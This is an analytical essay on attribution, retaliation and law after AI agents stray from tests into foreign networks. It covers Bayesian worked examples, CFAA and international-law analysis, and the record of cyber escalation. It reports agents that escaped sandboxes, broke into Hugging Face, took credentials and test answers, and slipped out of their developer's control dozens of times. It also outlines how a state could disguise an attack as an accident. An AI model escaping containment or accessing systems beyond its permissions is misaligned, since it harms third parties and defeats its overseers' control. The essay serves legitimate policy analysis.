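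Such scrutiny would produce false alarms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and the United States mistaking this for a rush to build superintelligence. Better security at the laboratories might not help either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles.

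Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that agreed limits, inspections and a known ladder of responses would make the race less volatile. This is a fair reply to the complaint about misperception, but it does not make the threat of attacking a nuclear power more credible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes it as hard to imagine that China or the United States would go to war over a rival's apparently harmless research, unless the rival's AI were visibly improving at an explosive rate. It also notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

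Whether MAIM would be stable or wise matters little to a victim judging an intrusion, because suspicion requires only that a rival might try sabotage, and most of the critics accept that one might. The idea has also reached people close to government. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, says that states' red lines on AI are unclear and that a lead of a few months could prompt strikes on AI infrastructure.

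Hendrycks and Khoja's most persuasive point is that intelligence agencies already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. That alone justifies considerable suspicion when a foreign intruder is found in an AI laboratory. For now, it is probably more reasonable to suspect theft than sabotage, because Mazarr finds little sign that either government believes a decisive moment is near.

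### A worked example

Some numbers show how a suspicious victim might weigh the evidence. They are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

In a hypothetical case, a government finds a foreign developer's agent in one of its laboratories and is 90% sure that somebody sent it. Investigators then discover that the agent took only the answers to a test. Few deliberate attackers would do that, so the probability of this behavior might be 0.1 if the intrusion was deliberate. An agent that had strayed from a test might well do it, so the probability might be 0.7 if the intrusion was accidental.

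Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A belief of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the intrusion was deliberate. Multiplying these odds by the ratio of the two probabilities gives the new odds:

9 × (0.1 ÷ 0.7) ≈ 1.29, which is a belief of 1.29 ÷ 2.29 ≈ 56%

The developer now says that it was an accident. Nearly all innocent developers would say so, but so would many guilty ones, while the rest kept quiet or denied everything. Suppose that the probability is 0.9 if the intrusion was accidental and 0.6 if it was deliberate:

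1.29 × (0.6 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.86, which is a belief of 0.86 ÷ 1.86 ≈ 46%

Evidence of what the agent took lowered the government's belief by 34 percentage points, and the developer's statement by only 10. On its own, the statement would have lowered it from 90% to about 86%.

| Starting belief that it was deliberate | After learning what the agent took | After the developer's statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
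| 50% | 12.5% | 8.7% |
| 70% | 25% | 18% |
| 90% | 56% | 46% |
| 99% | 93% | 90% |

The government's starting belief matters far more than the statement. A government that is initially 50% sure the intrusion was deliberate ends up almost certain it was an accident, while one that is initially 99% sure still thinks it was very probably deliberate. Building trust before an incident may therefore do more good than the best explanation afterwards. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how American policymakers could convince rivals that the United States would not use powerful AI to dominate them. Both proposals aim to avert preventive war, but a government that believed such assurances would also be less likely to suspect that a stray agent's intrusion was deliberate.

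The example favors the developer more than the July case would have, because OpenAI's agents took credentials and private code as well as test material. If a spy and a stray agent are equally likely to take all of that, the theft is not evidence either way, and a government that began 90% sure the intrusion was deliberate would still be 86% sure after OpenAI's statement. Hugging Face presumably began much less sure, because the suspect was an American customer with no obvious reason to attack it.

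The calculation also treats the two clues as independent. But an attacker who planned to blame a stray agent would make sure the agent took some test answers, and would then certainly claim an accident. If the victim suspects such a plan, the claim is even weaker evidence of an accident than the table shows.

### When retaliation pays

How sure does the victim need to be before it retaliates? Let *p* be its belief that the intrusion was deliberate. Let *B* be the gain from answering a real attack, mainly by deterring the next one, and let *C* be the cost of punishing an accident, including whatever the innocent side does in return. The expected value of retaliating is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, compared with zero for doing nothing. Retaliation pays when this is positive, which means when *p* is greater than

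*p\** = *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 50%. The government in the example would retaliate at 56%, before the developer's statement, but not at 46%, after it. A statement that changes the probability only slightly can therefore change the decision when the victim is close to the threshold. If the loss is three times the gain, the threshold is 75% and the government would not retaliate either way. If the gain is three times the loss, the threshold is 25% and it would retaliate despite the statement.

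The threshold also depends on the kind of retaliation. Between nuclear powers, wrongly launching a missile strike would be so disastrous that *p\** is close to 100%. Wrongly hacking the other side seems much less harmful, so a government may hack back on far weaker evidence, which is one reason to expect mistaken retaliation to start small.

A crisis makes retaliation more likely in several ways. The starting belief rises. *B* also rises, because a government that fears an imminent attack on its military networks thinks it has a lot to gain by acting first. The government also has less time to wait for more evidence. The formula leaves out the option of waiting, which in peacetime is usually the best choice even for a victim above the threshold, since it can expel the intruder, ask for the developer's records and retaliate later if the answers are bad. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* notes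 that decision-makers in a crisis may feel they cannot wait. It adds that they might still refrain, for instance because they have several adversaries and might punish the wrong one, or because the quarrel isn't worth a war.

### An excuse that attackers can use too

In the example, 60% of guilty developers claimed an accident. That share would soon rise if victims routinely accepted the excuse, because attackers would learn to use it. Once guilty developers claim an accident as often as innocent ones, the claim carries no information, and the government's estimate of the chance that the intrusion was deliberate stays at 56%. If attackers also learn to take test answers as often as stray agents do, the estimate stays at 90%.

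The accidents of 2026 have made it more plausible for a state to blame a break-in on an AI model that escaped during a test. A few years ago this excuse would have sounded absurd, but now the state could cite the incidents involving Hugging Face, Medicare and several others. Because of these cases, victims should start out somewhat less confident that an intrusion was deliberate, but attackers can also cite them to pass off a deliberate intrusion as an accident.

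The absence of an order to attack does not quite prove that an intrusion was an accident. A state could give an agent a test, knowing that the answers were on the target's servers, and deliberately leave the sandbox poorly secured. No instruction would mention the target, the logs would be genuine, and the staff who ran the test could sincerely deny any intent to attack. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, and it would be an unreliable method, since the agent might go somewhere else.

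Human intruders also struggle to reassure their victims. Lohn lists the difficulty of signalling intent among the features that characterize cyber conflict. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* argues that an intruder probably could not convince its victim that it meant no attack, because the intruder could change its mind at any time. A developer can offer slightly more reassurance than a spy agency, since it can switch its agent off and has no reason to want continued access. But the stolen passwords still exist, so the victim has to replace them whatever it believes about the developer's intent.

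If victims refused to accept the excuse that an intrusion was accidental, innocent developers would have no reason to come forward. A better policy is for victims to accept the excuse as a reason not to retaliate, but still insist that the developer pay for the damage and return what the agent took. Attackers would then gain less from falsely claiming an accident, and honest developers would lose only what they already owed.

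### What would make the claim believable

To show that an intrusion was accidental, a developer needs to do something that an innocent party could accept but a deliberate attacker would hate to do. According to Slayton's summary in Nye and colleagues, one of Buchanan's remedies for mistrust between states is similar: states should send signals that require a sacrifice, such as publishing software vulnerabilities they could have kept for their own hackers.

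A deliberate attacker would lose the most by confessing before the victim has noticed anything, because the confession would end the operation and tell the victim what to repair. Suppose, again for illustration, that 30% of innocent developers would find the intrusion and confess before discovery, but only 2% of deliberate attackers would. A confession would then cut the government's estimate of the chance that the intrusion was deliberate from 56% to about 8%. Silence would raise it only to about 64%, because many innocent developers do not know what their agents have done.

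Anthropic made confessions of this kind in July, when it contacted victims that had noticed nothing. OpenAI's admission to Hugging Face was a weaker signal because it came four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in and said that it had told law enforcement. A sceptic could say that OpenAI expected to be exposed. Even an early confession is imperfect evidence, because an attacker that already has everything it wanted gives up much less by confessing.

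An attacker also loses useful tools by disclosing the methods its agent used. Hackers can use a vulnerability repeatedly while the software's maker does not know about it, but they lose it once the maker issues a fix. OpenAI reported one such flaw to JFrog, the maker of its internal package server, on 6 July, two days before its agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw. OpenAI had no outside victim to placate at the time, which makes the report more convincing than one written after an accusation. It later reported the other flaws and worked with JFrog to test the fixes.

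An outside investigation can be a strong test of intent if the victim chooses the investigators and they can question staff and examine records without warning, because a deliberate attacker would risk exposure at every interview. The inquiry at OpenAI was useful but a weaker test, because the company invited the investigators and could redact what they published. A foreign government might also regard an American research group as part of the other side. The test works much better for companies than for states. A military laboratory would refuse foreign inspectors even if it were innocent, so the victim could learn very little from its refusal.

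An attacker risks less by sharing logs than by allowing an inspection, because it can edit the logs or have an AI model write false ones. The victim can make logs harder to fake by keeping part of its own record secret. If the developer's logs then correctly show what the agent did at a time or on a server that the victim has never mentioned, they are probably genuine, at least as a record of actions. They are weaker evidence about whether anyone ordered the intrusion, because someone may have given the order in an unrecorded conversation. Logs also contain trade secrets, so an innocent developer might be reluctant to share them and look guilty as a result.

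Halting the model is mainly useful for safety. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the research prototype's family of models and locked away their weights, and that on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and the models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version it had since found. If the developer can miss a copy for several days, a foreign victim can hardly check that none is running. A deliberate attacker could also halt one model publicly and use another. Halting a leading model in the middle of a race would be a real sacrifice, but a rival that gains from the halt has a reason to say it is not yet convinced.

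Compensation is the weakest evidence about intent, because a state that ordered an attack can pay as easily as a company that had an accident. It can still prevent retaliation if the victim would lose the money by retaliating. When the developer's offer is worth *S* to the victim, retaliation is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than (*C* + *S*) ÷ (*B* + *C*). With *B* and *C* equal, an offer worth a fifth of *B* raises the threshold from 50% to 60%. The government in the example, which puts the probability at 56%, would then hold back even though it still thinks the attack was probably deliberate.

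## What the law allows the victim to do

After deciding who sent the agent and whether anyone meant to, the victim must choose a lawful response. A company can call the police and sue for its losses, but it may not break into the intruder's machines. A state has more options, but it can use the strongest only if another state is legally responsible, and a state will rarely be responsible for a private company's runaway test.

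### Whether the developer has committed a crime

The American law firm Alston & Bird (2026) says that what the July agents did would have been a crime if a person had knowingly done it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030) punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and thereby obtains information. Because a company can commit this offence but software cannot, a prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's servers, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI did.

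Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, look for a way round this in the part of the Act that covers recklessly causing damage. They argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some outside connection could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk. The Act's wording counts against this argument, because the offence still requires intentional access, and recklessness is enough only for the damage that follows. Carelessly letting a model get into someone else's system would not seem to be enough. The Act also defines "damage" as impairing data or a system, so copying files might not count.

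The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same weakness. Robert Morris, who wrote the 1988 worm, misjudged how fast it would copy itself, but he meant it to enter other people's computers, and the appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove intent only for the entry. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a software update accidentally damaged a customer's car, but Porsche had sent the update on purpose. Schneier asked how the July case differed from the Morris worm, and one answer is that OpenAI was trying, however badly, to keep its agents contained.

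A prosecutor's better argument would be that OpenAI staff had known since May that agents were reaching the internet, and that the company restarted the test anyway. Courts sometimes treat people as intending a result they knew was practically certain. But the prosecutor would have to show that someone who let the test continue expected the agents to enter strangers' systems, which is much harder than showing they should have worried about it.

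Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* has a similar result. Its basic offence requires that a person intends to secure access to a program or data, and knows at the time that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not be aimed at any particular computer, so a developer that wanted its agent to break into real systems could not defend itself by saying it had never heard of the victim. A more serious offence covers recklessly impairing a computer, and its definition of "doing an act" includes "causing an act to be done", which seems to cover the use of AI agents. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) doubts that this offence reaches a developer that is unaware of the intrusion. It reads the recklessness as concerning the harm from an act that the person already knows to be unauthorised, and such a developer has no such knowledge. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous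 AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) describes a possible gap in the law, and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a dangerous system should be a separate offence.

American policy has become stricter, though the offence has not changed. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI "to illegally access or damage a computer". Prosecutors must still prove that the access was illegal. When Cohen and colleagues wrote in August, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

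### Suing without proving intent

A victim can sue for negligence without proving intent. It has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and so caused a loss that a careful company would have foreseen. HSF Kramer thinks these familiar principles are adequate for cases involving an AI agent, which cannot be sued itself because it is not a legal person. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that each new incident makes the next one more foreseeable. The main obstacle is that American and English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial harm, which is most of what a hacked company usually suffers.

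An employer can be liable for what an employee does at work even if the employer knew nothing about it. Courts have not yet decided whether to treat an AI agent like an employee. If they did, victims would no longer need to prove that the developer had been careless.

A claim for breach of contract also doesn't require intent, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks it may be the most immediate claim where an agent has broken a platform's terms of use. GitHub reportedly confirmed that the British institute's agents had done so. But only a victim that has a contract with the developer can bring this claim. Hugging Face had OpenAI as a customer, but a foreign ministry may have no contract with OpenAI.

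The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue, normally if their losses reach $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. But the victim has to prove a violation of the Act, which again raises the question of whether the access was intentional. The Act also expressly rules out suits for the negligent design of software.

The lawsuits over the July intrusion rely on state law instead. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in San Francisco, asking the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains the legal theory. California's computer crime law covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a system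 or causes someone else to do so. Another California law, in force since January, bars a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The new law prevents OpenAI from defending itself by blaming its agents, but it does not obviously satisfy the requirement that OpenAI knew what they were doing. OpenAI can still say that it did not know. The law also refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the agents entered another company's servers, not the nonprofit's. A victim such as Hugging Face would have a stronger case.

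California's suit, filed on 16 November, avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on a hacking offence. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about how safely it tests its models. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order, the profits from the alleged misconduct and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging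 Face hack*).

The complaint also reveals that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents may not have been intrusions, but Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

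These are allegations, and a court may reject the legal theory. But California, in arguing for legal responsibility, calls the event "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". A foreign government that wanted to present a later accident as an American attack could quote California's lawyers.

### Why a hacked company may not hack back

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids a company to enter an intruder's machine to delete files stolen from it, and a company that does so acts on purpose, unlike the developer. The Act exempts the lawfully authorised work of American law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not victims. It also protects computers abroad if their use affects American commerce. The British offences contain no exception for victims either. Mishcon de Reya warns that a defender that reached beyond its own network would have to hope that prosecutors chose not to charge it. The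 ban also protects bystanders. The July agents were working from a program that belonged to a customer of Modal, which a counterattack could easily have hit.

In August the US government began allowing vetted American companies to spy on foreign criminal groups or disrupt their systems, under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). Federal officials must approve each operation in writing and control it throughout. A hacked company can pass its evidence to one of these firms, which may then propose an operation.

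The programme is for use against foreign non-government groups that commit cyber-enabled crime. A foreign developer that made an honest mistake should not qualify as a target if the crime requires intent. But officials are to assume that a group is independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that nothing in the memorandum excludes AI agents from such operations, and warns that agents that went off target could provoke a military confrontation. If officials wrongly assumed that a state laboratory was independent, an American contractor's agent might attack it with Washington's written approval.

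### When a private developer's conduct counts as the state's

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on state responsibility. Courts and governments accept most of them as a statement of existing law, though they are not a treaty. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act when its conduct breaches one of its international obligations. So a victim has to show both that the conduct was the state's and that it breached an obligation.

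International law treats the conduct of a state's organs, such as its ministries, armed forces and agencies, as the state's own, even if the organ exceeded its authority or disobeyed instructions. The emails that the British institute's agents sent under false names were therefore legally Britain's conduct, whether or not any official had approved them. Britain would be responsible for a wrongful act only if the emails also broke a rule of international law.

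A private company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. According to Nayak and colleagues, the court found that financing, organising and equipping the rebels, choosing targets and planning the operation as a whole were not enough. The state must have "effective control" of the particular operation. A war crimes tribunal later proposed a looser test of overall control, but the Commission kept the stricter one. Nayak and colleagues add that an agent's autonomy makes no difference to this test either.

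By that standard, an American developer's own tests are not the conduct of the United States merely because the developer also works for the government. Many developers do such work. *AI-Cyber Operations* reports that the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies in May, including OpenAI and Google, to use their technology on classified systems. It also cites reports that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. A foreign government might find the legal distinction unconvincing. Companies in the August programme, by contrast, act under federal direction, so their operations would very probably count as conduct of the United States.

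A state can also become responsible for conduct afterwards by acknowledging it and adopting it as its own. When students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it. The International Court of Justice held that this made the occupation an act of the Iranian state. A government that learned of an accidental intrusion and then announced that it would keep the stolen files might well have adopted the intrusion, though mild approval would not be enough.

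Even if the intrusion is not the state's act, the state may be at fault for letting it happen. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the court held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

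The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of international lawyers set out how existing law applies to cyber operations, includes this duty. The group limited it to operations with serious consequences, and most of its members did not think states had to monitor networks in advance. According to Just Security, the duty arguably extends to harm abroad from AI agents developed on a state's territory, even when the cause is a malfunction. France and the Netherlands accept that the duty applies in cyberspace, while Britain and Israel doubt that it is binding there. Even where it applies, it would seldom cover an unintended intrusion, because the government usually learns of the intrusion only after it is over.

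### Whether an accident excuses the state

International law has no general rule that a wrongful act must be intentional. The Commission left that question to each particular obligation. A state whose own agent strays into a foreign network therefore cannot escape responsibility just by showing that nobody intended it. The state might plead *force majeure*, which can excuse a ship that a storm drives into foreign waters. But the event must be irresistible or unforeseen, be beyond the state's control, and make compliance materially impossible. The excuse also fails if the state helped to cause the situation, so a state whose agency had switched off the agent's safeguards and left a connection open would find it hard to use.

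It is harder for a victim to say which rule the intrusion broke. The Tallinn group concluded that spying is not unlawful in itself. A prohibited intervention requires coercion, which is hard to do by accident. That leaves the rule that states must respect one another's sovereignty, and states disagree about what it forbids online. According to Lawfare, France and the African Union, which represents 55 states, take the broadest view. They hold that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another state's territory is unlawful, whatever its effects. Britain said in 2018 that no separate rule of sovereignty applies to cyber operations. The Tallinn group mostly agreed that an operation breaks the rule if it causes physical damage, disables equipment or interferes with government functions. It could not agree about anything milder, such as copying files.

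### Countermeasures, and who pays for a mistake

If a state is responsible for a breach of international law, the state it wronged may take countermeasures. These are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the responsible state stop or repair the wrong, such as disrupting a government server in that country. Only states have this right, so a hacked company cannot take countermeasures itself.

Under the Commission's articles, the wronged state must ask the responsible state to comply before taking countermeasures. It must normally also announce its plans and offer to negotiate, although it may act at once if it urgently needs to preserve its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury, reversible as far as possible, and free of armed force, and they must end when the other state complies. They may not be used to punish. If the agent has already left, the victim may use countermeasures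 only to get what it is still owed, such as compensation or the deletion of the copied files. Britain does not accept that a state must always give warning before it responds to a covert cyber intrusion, since a warning could reveal its capabilities.

According to the Commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures acts at its own risk and may be responsible for its own wrongful conduct if it has misjudged the situation. The Tallinn group expected states to act as a reasonable state would in the same circumstances, but it set no fixed standard of proof. The United States, Britain and France all say they have no legal duty to publish their evidence.

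A state that retaliates against an innocent country has therefore committed a wrong of its own, and that country may respond with countermeasures. Each side could sincerely believe that it was enforcing the law. The rule should make governments more careful, because it makes punishing an accident riskier, but it provides no way to establish the facts before the two sides start retaliating.

A victim that is unsure has two safer choices. It can do something unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats or refusing to buy the developer's products, without proving that anyone broke the law. If an intrusion puts an essential interest in grave and imminent danger, the victim may also plead necessity and take the only action that would remove the danger, perhaps disabling a foreign server, even before it knows who is responsible. The Commission set the threshold for necessity very high, and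 few accidents in 2026 came close to it.

### Armed self-defence

The UN Charter allows a state to use force only in self-defence after an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Most states reserve the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force and judge a cyber operation by its scale and effects. An operation that killed people or wrecked a power station might qualify. The Tallinn group agreed that stealing data does not. The United States has a lower threshold than most states and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force, but copying files is not a use of force.

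A government would also have to persuade its allies that the attack was grave enough and that a state was legally responsible for it. *The law of cyber self defense is far from clear* (Roll Call, 2015) quotes Benjamin Brake, who thought proving state responsibility would be a major hurdle when the hacker was ostensibly private but had murky ties to a government.

The Tallinn group considered an accident in which a spying operation unexpectedly caused serious damage to the target's infrastructure. Some members would not call this an armed attack. The majority thought that intent was irrelevant and only scale and effects mattered, but that any armed response would still have to be necessary. The necessity requirement protects an honest developer's country quite well, because if the agent has stopped and its owner is helping with repairs, the victim has nothing left to defend against.

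### What states have promised each other

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. The UN General Assembly then called on all states to follow them. The norms are voluntary, and breaking one does not give anyone the right to take countermeasures.

Under the most useful norm for an unintended intrusion, states should consider all relevant information about an incident, including its wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the consequences. The report containing this norm also warns that an operation's origin in a state's territory may be insufficient to attribute it to that state. If American officials had applied this in 1998, they would have been slower to suspect Iraq on the basis of one internet provider in the Emirates.

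Under two other norms, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts, and should respond to appropriate requests for help when malicious acts threaten critical infrastructure. The wording of these norms fits accidents badly, because a private company's mistake is usually not an internationally wrongful act and is not malicious. Not every state counts an AI laboratory as critical infrastructure, either. A government that did not want to help could cite any of these gaps without openly abandoning the norms.

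### An American agent in a Chinese laboratory

Suppose that an American developer's agent strays from a test, enters the network of a Chinese state laboratory, copies some files and leaves.

China could open a criminal case. Its criminal code makes it an offence to intrude into computer systems concerned with state affairs, national defence or advanced science and technology. The offence requires intent, so the developer would have much the same defence as in America, but it would have to persuade a Chinese court. The laboratory could also try to sue in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows governmental bodies to sue and covers many foreign computers, but the laboratory would still have to prove intentional access.

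China would have a weak legal case against the United States itself. The developer is not an American state organ, and on these facts nobody in government directed the operation. Even on the broadest view of sovereignty, only an intrusion by a state violates it. If the US government knew nothing of the intrusion until the agent had left, it did not knowingly allow it. China could protest, ask for the files back and ban the developer's products, but it could not lawfully take countermeasures.

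The answer changes with the facts:

| What happened | Is the United States responsible? | China's strongest lawful response |
|---|---|---|
| A private test went wrong, as above | Probably not | Protest, prosecution, sanctions on the developer |
| The agent is still inside, and Washington knows but does nothing | Perhaps, for its own inaction | Countermeasures, if the duty is binding and the harm serious |
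| A US agency ran the test, or Washington adopted the intrusion | Yes, on the French and African Union view of sovereignty | Countermeasures, on that same view |
| A US agency's agent put the laboratory's computers out of action | Yes, on most views | Countermeasures without force |
| A US agency's agent caused deaths or destruction on the scale of a bombing | Yes | Armed force, if still necessary |

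The law restrains the victim less than the first row suggests. If copying files from a foreign network breaks no international rule, as many governments prefer to believe about their own spying, then China's intelligence services could break into the American developer's network and copy its files in return. They would not need to justify this as a countermeasure or prove who had sent the agent. The Chinese hackers would be criminals under American law, but the American government would have little basis for a complaint under international law unless it took the French view.

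China would have to choose its response before it knew which row of the table applied, because an agency's test and a company's test could leave the same traces in the laboratory's network. Under the 2015 norm on considering all relevant information, the sensible step would be to ask the US government, which might not yet know about the intrusion.

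## Evidence on whether cyber incidents escalate

A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its network may be free to copy some files in return, or it may only complain. Nobody knows how often such accidents lead to something worse, because few have happened and the known victims were not rivals of the United States. The closest evidence comes from two decades of deliberate hacking between hostile states, and from surveys and wargames in which people or AI models respond to invented crises. Most of it suggests that governments seldom escalate over a hack. The worrying results involve nuclear systems or times when war already seems close.

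### The record of hacking between rival states

In *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness tried to replace speculation about cyber war with a list of every known incident between states with a history of hostility. Early figures, quoted by Shostack + Friends Blog (2012), showed 95 attacks among 20 of the 124 active pairs of rivals. A fuller count for the same years found 110 incidents. According to Duck of Minerva's *Cyber Spillover*, three of the 110 (under 3%) were connected to further tension between the governments.

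Version 2.0 of the dataset covers 2000 to 2020. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* reports that it contains 433 incidents, while the journal article by Maness, Valeriano and colleagues (2023) reports 429. About 61% were espionage, 28% were simple disruptions and 11% were more serious attacks that degraded the target's systems. The researchers score severity from one (probing a network) to ten (mass death). A few incidents score five or six, and none scores higher.

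The responses were also mild. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) cites a survey of incidents from 2000 to 2014 in which rivals mostly responded only to minor ones, usually at about the same severity. A Cato Institute paper on the years 2000 to 2016 states that attacks neither lead to further attacks nor deter them.

This dataset covers operations between rival states and excludes criminals and other non-state actors, so none of the agent intrusions known from 2026 would qualify. OpenAI is a company, and Australia is an American ally. A reviewer for H-Diplo/ISSF (2016) argued more generally that focusing on pairs of rival states misses much of what shapes cyber conflict, because non-state actors are often more important in it than states.

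The hackers in the dataset also chose their targets. A government that doesn't want a war will usually pick a target and method it expects the other side to tolerate, so the mild responses partly reflect the attackers' good judgement. A stray agent goes wherever it expects to find what its task requires, whether that is a statistics portal or a weapons laboratory, without considering what the other side will tolerate.

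Shostack + Friends Blog asked what counts as an incident and how the researchers had found the incidents they studied. States try to hide their hacking, and victims often keep quiet too. If the retaliation is also secret, a long exchange of attacks may appear in the data as a single incident or not at all.

Even a complete list would be too short to rule out a small but serious risk of war. As a statistical rule of thumb, if something has never happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. Even if none of the 433 incidents caused a war, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 433, or about 0.7%, which is one war in every 144 incidents. Nothing suggests that the rate is that high, but the data alone cannot exclude it.

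### What people say they would do

Surveys can test situations that have not yet occurred. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes an experiment with 800 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose to escalate offensively. In a related game, players playing leaders in Beijing tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments.

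In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider varied the means of an attack on the United States while keeping its effects comparable. Americans were less willing to support military retaliation when the means was a cyberattack. People seem to see hacking as a different kind of act from bombing, even when the damage is similar. This should help a developer whose agent has caused an expensive accident, because a leader who wanted to respond with force would probably have to persuade a reluctant public. But the survey respondents had nothing at stake, and an angry minister may act without regard to public opinion.

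### Why hacking is a poor way to escalate

Borghard and Lonergan think there are technical reasons why cyber incidents have rarely escalated. A state that wants to hit back hard with a cyberattack may have nothing ready. To damage a power grid, its hackers need access to that grid and malware that suits the grid's equipment, and the defenders can cut off the access at any time. General Paul Nakasone, who then headed US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its tools rarely lasted six months, whereas a guided bomb stays useful for years. Borghard and Lonergan argue that the resulting delays give leaders time to calm down and make their intentions clear.

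Cyberattacks also do limited damage. The 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power companies cut off 225,000 customers for several hours, and nobody reported a death. Hurricane Sandy left more than 8.5 million people without power in 2012, some of them for weeks, and about 50 Americans died because of the long outages. Borghard and Lonergan conclude that even a cyberattack that caused outages on that scale would kill few people compared with a limited conventional attack.

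States also have a reason not to retaliate through their secret access to an enemy's network: they usually lose that access, along with the intelligence they were collecting there. Military force seems out of proportion to a hack. Borghard and Lonergan name only two cases in which a state answered hackers with military force: the American drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas in 2019. Both opponents were non-state groups, and neither conflict grew as a result.

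The point about preparation is weaker now. OpenAI's agents took over much of Hugging Face's system in half a day. A government with agents like these could probably find something to attack within days, and it would worry less about using up a tool if an agent could soon make another. Power stations and military networks should remain harder to attack, because many have no internet connection and run custom software. The points about limited damage and proportion still look sound, since they depend much less on speed. Borghard and Lonergan concede that one state may consider a response mild while its rival considers it grave.

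### Stuxnet and NotPetya

The Stuxnet malware destroyed centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, while showing the operators normal readings. It spread to computers around the world but did damage only at Natanz, because its makers had tailored it to the model of industrial controller there. The United States and Israel reportedly developed it (Acton, 2020, *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*), though neither government has officially confirmed its role. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, and The New York Times reported the American and Israeli roles in detail two years later. Iran did not respond with military force, but some analysts regard cyberattacks on US banks that began in 2011 as a form of revenge. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over those attacks.

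NotPetya struck Ukraine in June 2017 and quickly reached multinational companies. Borghard and Lonergan put the total cost at about $10 billion, including $300 million each for FedEx and the shipping company Maersk. No government treated the attack as an act of war. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack, and American sanctions followed in March. The 2020 indictment over the Olympics attack also covered NotPetya.

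NotPetya is the more reassuring of the two cases because it did far more damage than any known AI agent did in 2026, and governments still responded with sanctions and criminal charges. It also shows that governments can wait months before they answer an expensive attack.

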